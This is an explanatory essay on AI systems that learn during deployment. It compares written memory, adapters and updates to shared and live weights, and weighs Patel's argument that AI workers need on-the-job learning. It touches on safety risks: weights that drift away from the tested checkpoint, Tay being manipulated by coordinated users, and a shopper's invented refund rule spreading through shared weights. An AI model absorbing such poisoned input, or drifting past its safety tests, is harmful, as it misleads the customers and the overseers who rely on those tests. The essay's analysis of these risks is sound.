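# Commercial and capability pressures toward AI systems that learn on the job, and the safety practices at stake

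## Telling a frozen system from one that learns on the job

On-the-job learning is the lasting improvement of an AI system, after its release, from the work it does. Human employees routinely learn this way. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar products mostly do not, at least not in the way a neural network ordinarily learns. Their developers finish training a model before they test and release it, and the released model then stays the same until they replace it. This practice is frozen deployment. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of on-the-job learning is a main reason AI systems make poor workers, and developers have commercial reasons to add it. Much of current AI safety practice depends on frozen deployment, because the results of pre-release tests apply to the product in use only if it hasn't changed since testing.

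It is hard to tell from the outside whether a product learns. A chatbot can greet a returning user by name even though its model has not changed.

### What changes when a model learns

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is text split into short pieces called tokens, and the output is a probability for each possible next token. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in a similar way, using human ratings or tasks that a program can grade.

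Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. It runs the same calculation but doesn't change the weights. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment. A developer can keep hundreds of checkpoints, test one and deploy it. A checkpoint fixes the probabilities of the possible answers, but most products pick tokens partly at random, so two different replies to the same question don't prove that the system has learned anything.

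Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her name is Ana, and a week later it greets her by name. The program around the model saved her name in a database and, when she opened a new conversation, added it to the input before her first message. The model processed it like any other text, and its weights did not change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer on an AI news site, describes Claude's memory this way, and Oxford Martin AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from a governance research group, describes ChatGPT's the same way. If someone deletes the database entry, the model will no longer receive her name in new conversations. Praising the model doesn't change its weights either, although the developer may collect such feedback and train the next version on it.

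### Where a lesson can be stored

A continual learner is an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. An agent, in this sense, is a language model inside a program that lets it act over many steps, for instance by searching files or sending messages. The definition does not mention weights, and an update can sit in any of five places:

- the weights themselves;
- the context, meaning the text the model has in front of it in the current session;
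- a memory store, such as a folder of notes that the agent can search later;
- the surrounding program (researchers say "harness" or "scaffold"), which decides what the model sees and what happens to its output;
- the tools, such as a script that the agent wrote for one job and can run again on the next.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for such agents, puts the matter in notation. Write θ for the weights, s for the persistent state around them and e for the new experience. A learning update U takes all three and returns new values of θ and s. For a frozen model it becomes

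U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁),

so the weights come out as they went in and only the surroundings move on. A good deal can happen in those surroundings. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats prompts, memories, skill descriptions and routing rules as the thing that learns, and it makes the retention of old abilities a condition for accepting each change, because a harness can forget as well: an agent that rewrites its instructions to handle a new case may drop the line that handled an old one.

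The older usage is narrower. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), continual learning typically means that the weights change over time. A supplier who advertises "continual learning" may therefore be selling either a notes file or a network that retrains itself. Persistence is also a matter of degree. Context normally disappears when the session ends, but a session that runs for weeks can retain a lesson long enough to be useful.

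### Four kinds of on-the-job learning

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts methods by when an ability changes, where the system stores it and how the update works. Someone judging a product needs to know the first two, as well as who receives the change and whether anyone can reverse it. Four kinds of learning differ on these points.

| Kind | What changes | How often | Who is affected | How to undo it |
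|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory | Notes, files or summaries outside the weights | At any moment, often several times in a session | The user or organisation that owns the memory; more people if the supplier pools it | Edit or delete the entry |
| Customer-specific update | Weights that serve one customer, usually a small add-on to an unchanged base model | When enough data has gathered, or on a schedule | That customer only | Detach the add-on or restore an earlier one |
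| Periodic shared update | The weights that serve everyone | At each release, from hours to months apart | All users | Return everyone to an earlier checkpoint |
| Live update during use | Weights, while the system is answering requests | After each interaction or small batch | One user if the changing weights are private, otherwise all | Return to a snapshot, if the supplier saved one |

The small add-on is an adapter, a set of extra weights that leaves the original ones untouched. Adapters are already an ordinary commercial service. Google lets business customers build them for its Gemini models, and one takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. Periodic shared updates include the new model versions that companies release every few months. Cursor, a maker of coding software, has updated much more frequently, shipping weights trained on its users' sessions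 as often as every five hours. Live updates are found mostly in research. Google's Titans design, for example, attaches a small memory module whose weights change in real time in response to surprising input, while the main model stays frozen. Oxford Martin AIGI judged in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models.

Lessons get harder to undo further down the table. Anyone can read a note and delete it, provided they also find the summaries that repeat it. Lessons stored in weights can't be deleted this way. Oxford Martin AIGI compares repairing the weights to brain surgery and adds that nobody knows how to do it reliably. A supplier can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but the model then loses everything it learned after that point, including corrections that other customers wanted to keep.

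*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts systems into three levels by where the adaptation is stored. At CL1, in-context learning, information builds up over the turns of one session and then disappears. At CL2, the system can write to an external store and use it in later sessions. At CL3, the system's own parameters change after deployment in response to experience. A system can combine any of these levels, and CL2 and CL3 can run separately for each user or centrally for all.

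Written memory is CL2 and live updates are CL3. CL1 on its own matches none of the four kinds, because what the system learns is normally lost when the session ends. The other two kinds, adapters and shared updates, are only partly covered. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning that a user orders and new versions that a provider releases, because neither is continuous and autonomous. An adapter that retrains itself every night on a customer's tickets would therefore count as CL3, while one that the customer commissioned once would not count. The same distinction separates shared updates made by an automatic pipeline from a deliberate annual release, though a product that ships every few hours after some checks is hard to classify. The distinction matters less than it seems to for someone who relies on a safety test, because the weights differ from the tested ones in either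 case, and they need to know whether anyone tested the new weights before customers got them.

The word "frozen" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues call a system frozen only if it has none of the three mechanisms, so that a given input has the same distribution of outputs for every user at every time. Hardly any chatbot on the market meets that standard. Frozen deployment is a weaker condition that requires only the weights to stay fixed. A supplier can therefore truthfully say that its model is frozen while the product's behaviour shifts from week to week with the contents of its memory. The schemes also differ on how to classify an agent that rewrites its own surrounding program. Pacchiardi and colleagues put changes to an agent's architecture under CL3, but in practice such changes resemble written memory, because they are files that an engineer can inspect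 and restore.

### Why developers froze their models

The main technical reason is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. Researchers described it as early as 1989. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) explains that when a network learns task A and then task B, training on B changes the weights that A depended on. Nothing in that training penalises the damage, because it includes no examples of A.

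Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) show the effect on a small scale in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They trained a language model of half a billion weights on medical exam questions, then checked how well it still predicted ordinary text and answered trivia. Training all the weights or training an adapter improved exam results the most, but the model did clearly worse on both checks. A method that changed only a few rows of an added memory layer at each step stayed within about one point of the original model on both checks, but gained just 2.5 percentage points on the exam. Detaching an adapter restores the base model, but while it is attached, the customer still gets a model that has forgotten things.

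It has recently become less clear how permanent the loss is. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports experiments in which a model that had learned two sets of facts was then trained only on new ones. Recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the same training continued, and later began a slower decline. The training had moved all the old representations together, which hid the facts without erasing them. Recall did not always recover. When the new facts overlapped with both old sets, it fell without recovering, and in a language model with ordinary pretraining it recovered only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers. Still, a test immediately after an update may overstate what the model has lost.

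Cost is the next reason. A server holds one copy of the weights in its chips' memory and runs many users' requests through that copy in a batch. Much of the work is fetching the weights from memory, and batching shares that work across the requests. If each user had a different full set of weights, the server couldn't batch their requests this way, and each set would need its own memory. Adapters reduce the problem because users still share the large base model, but the server must keep track of which adapter goes with each request.

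Freezing also makes tests repeatable. An evaluator who receives a checkpoint can run the same tests twice, compare the results with those of last year's model, and write a report that stays valid until the next version. This assumes that the model tested is the model that ships, as Oxford Martin AIGI spells out. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote to a research conference on lifelong learning, points out that many methods for shaping a model's behaviour similarly presuppose a single static base model.

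The last reason is that some users are hostile. The standard example is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 for Americans aged 18 to 24. According to its website, "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). Within a day, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages and Microsoft had taken it offline. Two days after the launch, Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* that Peter Lee, the head of research, was "deeply sorry". In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Lee blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who exploited a vulnerability that the company had overlooked despite filters and stress tests.

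The evidence that Tay learned bigotry from its users is weaker than the usual account suggests. Tay posted many of its worst tweets because users asked it to repeat their words, which may have required no learning, and Lee's post did not identify the vulnerability. Tay does show how fast hostile users find a public system, and the worry about systems that learn is a reasonable inference from that. Transformer argues that if every piece of feedback changed the weights, bad actors could easily steer the model, and enough well-meaning users might wear away its original training.

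Better methods can reduce forgetting and serving costs. They do much less to address the other two reasons, because a system that learns faster also drifts sooner from the behavior that was tested and learns more from an attacker.

### A correction on Monday

A furniture retailer rents an AI support agent from a supplier. On Monday the agent tells a shopper that the retailer does not collect damaged sofas. The retailer's support manager joins the conversation and tells the agent that collection is free within 30 days. The agent gets the rest of the conversation right, as any current model would, because the correction is now in its context. On Tuesday another shopper asks the same question.

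With no memory and fixed weights, the agent repeats Monday's mistake. With written memory, it finds a note about sofa collection and answers correctly, unless the search misses the note because the new shopper wrote "couch". The weights haven't changed since Monday, so if the manager deletes the note, the agent will make the mistake again.

If the supplier relies on customer-specific updates, Tuesday's answer is probably still wrong because the correction is still queued for training. After the next training run, the retailer's adapter may give the right answer without a written note of the correction being stored anywhere. It may also apply the correction to armchairs, which could be right, or to garden furniture, which the retailer never collects. The update doesn't change the answers that a second retailer gets from the same supplier.

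Under periodic shared updates, Tuesday's answer is again wrong, and the eventual change reaches both retailers. Whether that helps depends on the lesson. "Check the returns policy before refusing" is useful to everyone, but "collection is free within 30 days" is false at the second shop, where the agent may now promise a service the shop does not offer. A live update could produce the right answer on Tuesday, or within minutes. If the live weights are shared, the false promise reaches the second retailer just as quickly, and there may be no chance to test the new version first. If the correction had come from a shopper who invented a refund rule, written memory would hold one bad note, while shared live weights would spread the invented rule to every customer.

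The shopper can't tell from the agent's answer on Tuesday morning whether the agent is relying on written memory, live updates, or instructions that the supplier quietly edited overnight. An outsider has to ask, and fairly concrete questions can distinguish the three cases.

- Which checkpoint, adapter and memory store produced each answer, and does the supplier keep a log? A product name is not enough, as Oxford Martin AIGI finds little transparency about how often developers update the models behind them.
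- Does Monday's lesson survive if the customer clears every stored note and opens a new session? The customer can try this, repeating the question many times to allow for random variation. If the lesson survives, either the weights or the supplier's instructions have changed.
- What triggers a change to the weights, and does a person approve it?
- Whose conversations go into an update, and who receives the result?
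- Who can write to the memory, and can one user's entry reach another user?
- Which tests run between a change and the first customer who gets it?
- Can the supplier restore Monday's system, for how long afterwards, and what else would disappear with the correction?

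## Judging the claim that missing learning keeps AI workers from being useful

The furniture retailer is irritated when its support agent forgets Monday's correction, but Patel claims that this kind of forgetting is the main reason companies can't hand whole jobs to AI systems. If he is right, a developer whose models learn at work could sell something close to an employee while its competitors sell a tool. Transformer reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast. Other researchers and writers have disputed nearly every step of the argument.

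### Patel's argument in 2025

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, began with his own business. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.) He had spent more than a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, find clips worth posting and help write essays. He rated the results five out of ten, and adjusting the instructions did not produce anything like the improvement he saw in his human editors. His argument has five steps, the last of them mostly implicit:

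1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A language model loses whatever it has picked up about a user's taste when the session ends.
3. Written notes cannot carry the skill into the next session.
4. Further training of the weights is no substitute, because someone has to build a training exercise for each small part of the job.
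5. Most office jobs depend on skill of this kind.

The claim implies that models will take over many separate tasks but few whole jobs. Patel guessed that if AI progress had stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have gone away.

Patel defends the claim about notes with an analogy to saxophone lessons. A child learns the instrument by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher dismissed each pupil at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who had never played. Patel thinks no pupil would ever learn this way, however good the instructions became. He also gives an example from using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which compresses long sessions into summaries. Afterwards, it would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to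 do worse in other fields, where less of the relevant knowledge is written down.

Patel's argument is weakest where it generalizes from his own work to everyone else's. He is one user, his tasks depended heavily on taste, and he was using mid-2025 models. His estimate about employment also assumes that AI progress would stop, which it didn't, so later events can't directly confirm or refute it.

### The version of 2026

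A year later Patel turned from the workplace to how developers train models. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* starts from their current bet that enough reinforcement learning will produce general ability. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones.

Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as scorable by a program, meaning that a thousand copies of the model can attempt it in parallel from an identical starting point. Coding qualifies because each copy can have its own duplicate of the same unfinished software. Online shopping is just as easy to score, but Amazon would block a thousand bots practising its checkout, so developers have to build imitation websites, which Patel expects them to manage. He sees no equivalent for building a company,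 winning a court case or running an election campaign. These attempts happen in the real world, the result can take years, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one decision changed.

Models need so many attempts because they learn little from each one. Patel estimates that they learn a millionth as efficiently as humans during training, a figure better read as "vastly worse" than as a measurement. He adds that the most useful information appears only after release: what happens inside customers' organisations, what people there want from the model, and which mistakes it tends to make. He estimates that developers use 30 to 50 percent of their computing power to serve users, which does little to improve the model. He concludes that models have to store what they learn from use in their weights, partly because keeping more in context takes more memory.

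Different discoveries would refute the two versions. The 2025 argument fails if notes or long contexts can hold what an employee learns. The 2026 argument could still be right in that case, because a developer would still have no practice data for politics or business. It fails if skills from practice on scorable tasks transfer to those fields, which Patel calls an open question. His evidence against transfer is weak. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones, and admits that he may be reading too much into it.

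Patel had pointed to better evidence in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Developers buy training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be pointless if the models could soon teach themselves at work. This spending shows only what developers expect, not what is possible, and a careful company might pay for these environments while also developing models that learn on the job. In the same essay, an AI researcher tells a biologist that he could easily train a model to do one of her tasks, deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. Patel responds that people are valuable because nobody has to set up such training for every detail of their work.

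### The case from child development

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI models with children. A toddler with a new toy may try it at random, copy another child or follow an adult's instructions, and she switches between these methods on her own. The three researchers say that deployed models learn "essentially nothing", and that more training data cannot fully make up for this because unusual cases never run out and the world keeps changing. This adds to Patel's argument, because it implies that even an AI worker that arrived perfectly trained would go out of date.

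They propose a design with three parts. System A learns by observation, as today's language models do when they predict text. It handles huge amounts of data well but has trouble telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting and can find new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts. System A can help by supplying a simplified picture of the world, so System B has fewer actions to try. System M selects the data to learn from and switches between the two systems, which engineers do now.

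The paper is a roadmap and reports no working system. It suggests only that the inability to learn "may explain some difficulties" in deployment. The plan for building System M calls for simulating millions of lifetimes with realistic physics and social behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. That is in tension with Patel's complaint that nobody can simulate business or politics. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, who have founded a company to build agents that learn continually, go further and argue that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent must keep updating from its own experience. The plan is compatible with their view if the simulations only have to teach a system how to learn, because the simulated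 worlds could then be varied without being accurate. Dupoux and colleagues have not yet shown that this works.

### Can notes and long contexts carry a skill?

Patel's critics have mostly disputed his claims that models start afresh and that notes can't make up for it. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, accepts that language models will not learn the way people do, but he thinks they will still learn. Models already pick up subtle context very quickly, and he expects larger models with more context to produce results "indistinguishable" from human learning. His evidence is the general trend and his impression that ChatGPT's memory had become much better for him.

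In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Patel's saxophone analogy. He argues that a user can restart the same model from an identical state as many times as needed and give it instructions hundreds of thousands of tokens long. The model can also use tools, including a program that makes a robot play the saxophone. For the problems Patel had met himself, Mowshowitz suggests starting each session with well-chosen examples of edits in Patel's style, and having programmers explain the reason for an optimisation in a code comment. He expected the second idea to work but had not tested it.

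A more general form of this reply is that if an employee needs six months to become productive, a model could keep six months of work in its context. The researcher Steven Byrnes objects to this in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, arguing that a model reading its context can only choose among the ideas its training equipped it to consider, so more text will not help if the right idea lies far outside them. This limit would matter a great deal for original science, but a furniture retailer's returns policy is well within what current models can understand.

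*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) measures how much agents gain from their own experience. It uses sequences of tasks in six fields, and each sequence has something hidden that an agent can discover and reuse. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with cryptic column names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that works out these conventions needs fewer queries for the later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

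Each system does the tasks twice, once keeping its experience and once with its state wiped before every task. Write r̄ₖ for its average score with experience, r̄₀ for its average score without, and r_max for the highest possible average. Its normalised gain is

(r̄ₖ − r̄₀) / (r_max − r̄₀),

the share of the available improvement that experience delivered. Subtracting r̄₀ removes the advantage of a model that was simply strong to begin with.

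The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, gained 25.4 percent, while the same model with a notepad gained 18.2 percent. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 percent with the full history and 7.8 percent with the notepad. The success of plain context, which needs no special machinery, gives Lambert some support. Patel can cite the smaller gains when a model condensed its experience into notes, and how far even the best system fell short of the maximum. However, the margins of error are wide, and Mem0, a separate memory tool, equalled the full history on GPT-5.4. Nobody knows how close to the maximum an ideal learner would get. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes weights, and stronger models have appeared since.

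Some of the failures came from poor judgment about evidence more than from a lack of storage. Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, describes an agent that forecast sales too high, lowered its forecast after feedback, decided it had gone too low, and returned to its original mistake. Another agent, which had a notepad, dismissed relevant information as belonging to a different study. Saving more text would not have helped either agent. Training the weights might, but only if it improved their judgment of what the evidence meant. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) raises a related doubt about whether the lessons a model writes for itself are general enough to help with unseen tasks.

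### Do jobs need this kind of learning?

Lambert also rejects the standard Patel sets. Aircraft makers stopped trying to imitate birds, and he thinks AI developers have no more reason to build systems that imitate employees. Companies may prefer systems that help their staff over systems that replace them. Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks models would have transformed the economy even if they had stayed near their 2025 level and never learned on the job, because companies would have rearranged their work around what the models could do.

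He adds that Patel's comparison is unfair because it overlooks a difference in effort. Employers and schools spend years training a person, and some new employees are unprofitable for years, while hardly anyone puts that much into preparing an AI system for a single role. The objection has some merit, but Patel did put in a hundred hours, and good employees do much of the preparing themselves, which is part of their value to an employer.

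Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, doubts that a lack of learning is usually the obstacle. He thinks people learn at work much as reinforcement learning does, by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thinks both are differences of degree, and both are shrinking. He suspects that simple fine-tuning would have fixed Patel's podcast tools if someone had offered it as an easy-to-use product. He also observed in 2025 that models could not match programmers who had three hours for a task. A three-hour task does not involve months of workplace experience, so something else was holding the models back.

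*The Agent's First Day* (2026) also supports Greenblatt's point that improvements other than learning on the job matter. It places agents as trainees in 50 simulated workplace scenarios, and Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller Google model, completed 35 percent of them. An agent that struggles this much on its first day may still struggle after six months, even with a perfect memory. Newer and larger models should do better, which would further support Greenblatt's point.

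Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* disputes the 2026 argument. It argues that the need for so much data is a feature of current algorithms, and that AI systems doing AI research could discover a method that learns from far fewer examples. This is a forecast, and the paper concedes that inefficient learning is an obstacle for now. Andrew Lampinen likewise argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that the field concentrated on the wrong problems, but he maintains that people are still better at continual learning than AI.

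The critics who stress data efficiency are closer to Patel's view than they may appear. If a support agent changed its weights after every conversation but needed ten thousand corrections to learn the sofa rule, the retailer would gain little from the updates. A supplier can therefore offer weight updates without solving the problem Patel describes, and a customer should ask how many examples the agent needs to learn a new rule.

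### What happened after Patel made the claim

Models with fixed weights went on to do much longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about as long as METR's tasks can measure reliably. Between the two reports, a correction to the method lowered some values by up to a fifth, too little to change the trend. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), which tests agents on office tasks such as sending email, updating customer records and scheduling meetings, found that completion has roughly doubled since 2024, when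 the best agent completed 43 percent of tasks.

This shows that developers can extend what a model does alone without giving it any lasting ability to learn. It is good evidence for Lambert's and Greenblatt's views, and it weakens any claim that progress has to wait for continual learning. But it provides little evidence about whether an AI worker would do its hundredth task at a company better than its first, because METR's agents start each task fresh. A success rate of one in two is also much lower than most employers would accept.

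Sales grew quickly too. Sherwood News (2026), in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported that it had since doubled to over $40 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, according to a single source cited by Reuters (August 2026) in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

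Customers evidently find these products worth paying for without live weight updates. We can't tell from revenue whether they are buying tools for their staff or replacements for them, and Patel's argument is compatible with large sales of tools. Many of the products also have written memory, so their sales don't show how much customers would pay for systems that learn nothing. Better models and trial projects could explain much of the growth.

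Profits at the companies using AI look less impressive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Patel would predict this if agents can do tasks but never grow into jobs. The same result could also occur if agents make too many mistakes, if firms have connected them badly to their other systems, or if profits take a few years to appear. The 37 percent figure also doesn't measure the size of the effects, which could be much larger than before.

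In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. The figure leaves out failed tasks, so it cannot show how often agents fail, but it does show that people remain part of the work at a company with a strong incentive to automate it. Whether missing learning explains the interventions depends on what those people were doing. If they kept explaining the same local convention, the agents were failing to retain what they had been told. If they fixed a different mistake each time, the agents were unreliable. If they granted access to a system or chose between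 two research directions, memory would have changed little.

The record since 2025 is strong evidence that AI systems can be useful without learning on the job. It does not settle Patel's narrower claim that, without such learning, a useful system cannot become a good employee. Developers can feel pressure to add learning even if only the narrower claim is true, or if their customers just believe it.

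### A test that could separate the explanations

The evidence would favour Patel if the performance gap between a new employee and an AI agent grew with time on the job. The two would start out about level, but the employee would improve while the agent kept making mistakes that someone had already corrected. Rival explanations predict different patterns.

| Explanation | First week | Sixth month | What closes the gap |
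|---|---|---|---|
| Missing learning | Agent about level with a new employee | Employee well ahead; agent repeats corrected mistakes | A way to retain experience |
| Unreliability | Agent behind even on work that needs no local knowledge | Errors still frequent, and different each time | A stronger model or better checking |
| Poor integration | Agent lacks documents, permissions or tools | Little change | Access and a good handbook, without any experience |
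| Slow adoption | Agent does well on the few cases it gets | Still few cases | Managers who give it more work |

The furniture retailer could find out which pattern it has. It would keep one checkpoint for the full six months, since a new model halfway through would improve the scores for reasons unrelated to learning. During the first week and again in the sixth month, it would give the same set of fresh customer cases to several workers:

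- the agent with all its memory wiped before each case;
- the agent with everything it has accumulated since the first day;
- the agent with its memory wiped, but with a handbook written by the retailer's best employees;
- if the supplier offers one, a copy whose weights the supplier has trained on the retailer's cases;
- employees who started at the beginning of the test, and others hired that week.

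Managers would grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. Some cases should need only general competence, some should depend on the retailer's own rules, and some should involve rules that changed during the six months. The retailer should also count how often each worker repeats a mistake after being corrected. Because everyone faces the same cases, a difficult month would not be mistaken for a failure to learn. The new hires' results would show how well people do without experience at the retailer.

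Suppose that in the sixth month the wiped agent scores 70 out of 100 and the agent that kept its memories scores 74. Experience has added 4 of a possible 30 points, or 13 percent. New hires score 60 and experienced employees score 85, so experience has added 25 of a possible 40 points for them, or 63 percent. The agent started ahead of the new hires but now trails the experienced employees, as Patel would predict.

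Giving the wiped agent the handbook then tests Patel's saxophone argument that notes can't teach a skill. If the agent scores 84 with the handbook, notes can teach the skill, and the retailer's problem was that nobody had written them. If it stays near 74 and the copy with trained weights reaches 84, Patel is right about notes, and the retailer has a reason to pay for weight updates. If neither the handbook nor the training helps, the retailer should look for weak judgment or missing access before concluding that memory is the problem.

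A test at one retailer would not show whether the claim holds for office work in general. The retailer's rules may be far easier to write in a handbook than Patel's sense of what makes a good clip, so the test would need repeating in jobs where experienced people find it hard to explain what they know.

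## Choosing where lessons are stored and how they are learned

The furniture retailer could use the handbook test to find out whether written notes are enough for its support agent. The agent's developer has to answer the same question for thousands of customers, so cost matters to it as much as accuracy. It would probably start with a longer context and written memory, which leave the weights unchanged and are easier to build and undo than adapters, retraining on usage or new architectures.

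### Longer context

The simplest way to keep a lesson is to keep the session open. When a model processes a token, each of its layers computes a "key" and a "value", two lists of numbers that the model uses to draw on that token when processing later ones. The server keeps these lists in the KV cache, or context memory. A correction takes effect immediately, without changing the weights.

The main cost is memory. MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing*, documentation from a data-storage company, works it out for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. The model has 80 layers, each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, each of these contains 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

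2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

or about 320 KB per token. A context of 128,000 tokens, roughly a 300-page book, therefore takes 42 GB. The weights take 140 GB, so four users with full contexts need more memory than the model itself. If a support agent reads and writes 30,000 tokens per working day, six months of experience comes to about 3.75 million tokens and 1.2 terabytes.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares this with what the weights can store. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

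(70 × 10⁹ × 16) ÷ (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.075 bits per training token.

The context memory uses about 2.6 million bits per token, 35 million times as much as the weights. Patel thinks this helps explain why models learn so quickly from context and so slowly from training. In his 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he had put an earlier version of the comparison to Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. Karpathy agreed, and described the knowledge in the weights as a "hazy recollection" and the context as working memory.

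The ratio compares storage space, not the amount learned. A server can recompute the whole cache from the text and the weights, so the cache adds no information to them. The ratio also depends on the model. According to ByteByteGo's engineering explainer *Why An LLM’s Memory Gets Expensive and How to Fix It*, DeepSeek-V3 needs only about 70 KB per token, while comparable models with a more common design need 192 to 328 KB. Long contexts therefore take less memory in DeepSeek-V3, but the memory still grows with every token.

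Developers can also compress the cache. *Cartridges* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, trains a small cache of fixed size to stand in for a long text, such as a codebase that a whole team uses. The training can run overnight, when computing power is cheap. This suits material that changes slowly, because a new correction would have to wait for the next training run or sit in the ordinary context until then.

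### Written memory

Written memory keeps most of the text outside the context and loads only what the agent needs. At the end of a job, the agent writes short notes and longer documentation. The surrounding program shows the agent the notes in every later session, and the agent can search the documentation when necessary. Searching stored text and adding the results to the input is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

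Some people expect this "prosaic" form of continual learning to be enough for most jobs. They reason that models already learn well from context and lack only good notes, which developers can train them to write. In one proposed method, a model finishes a task and writes notes for a fresh copy of itself. The copy then attempts the same task, a similar one or an unrelated one. Training rewards the first model for the copy's results, minus a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks are meant to teach the copy when to ignore a note. When the developer releases a better model, that model receives the old notes and can improve them. General ability would then come from new releases, and knowledge of a particular workplace from the notes.

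This training method is still a sketch, but the space required looks manageable. If half of a million-token context is reserved for notes, an agent that adds 10,000 tokens a day fills that half in 50 days, and one that adds 1,000 a day fills it in 500. Detailed documentation on disk doesn't count towards the limit. Agents can also use less context while they work. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on whether learning in the weights is closer than people assume, describes a method called Context-Folding, which trains an agent to do each subtask in a separate branch and keep only a summary, so that it needs about a tenth as much active context.

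Writing good notes is hard because the model has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. It may save trivia and leave out the reason for a decision, as Patel found with his coding agent's summaries. The search can miss the right note, and some models apply notes where they are irrelevant. These mistakes are at least visible and easy to correct.

### Adapters

If notes fail, the developer can train an adapter. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the extra weights form two thin matrices beside an original one. Take one square matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which has 67,108,864 weights. An adapter of rank 16 replaces it in the calculation with

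W + BA,

where B is 8,192 by 16 and A is 16 by 8,192. Together they have 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 weights, about 0.39 percent of the original matrix. The adapter is small because it passes every input through only 16 numbers, and this also limits how it can alter the output.

A model shaped like Llama 3 70B has two matrices of this size in each of its 80 layers. Adapting all of them adds about 42 million weights, or 84 MB, which is the same amount of memory as 256 tokens of context, or roughly 200 words. An adapter that had actually learned the retailer's handbook would therefore take up much less memory than the handbook does in context.

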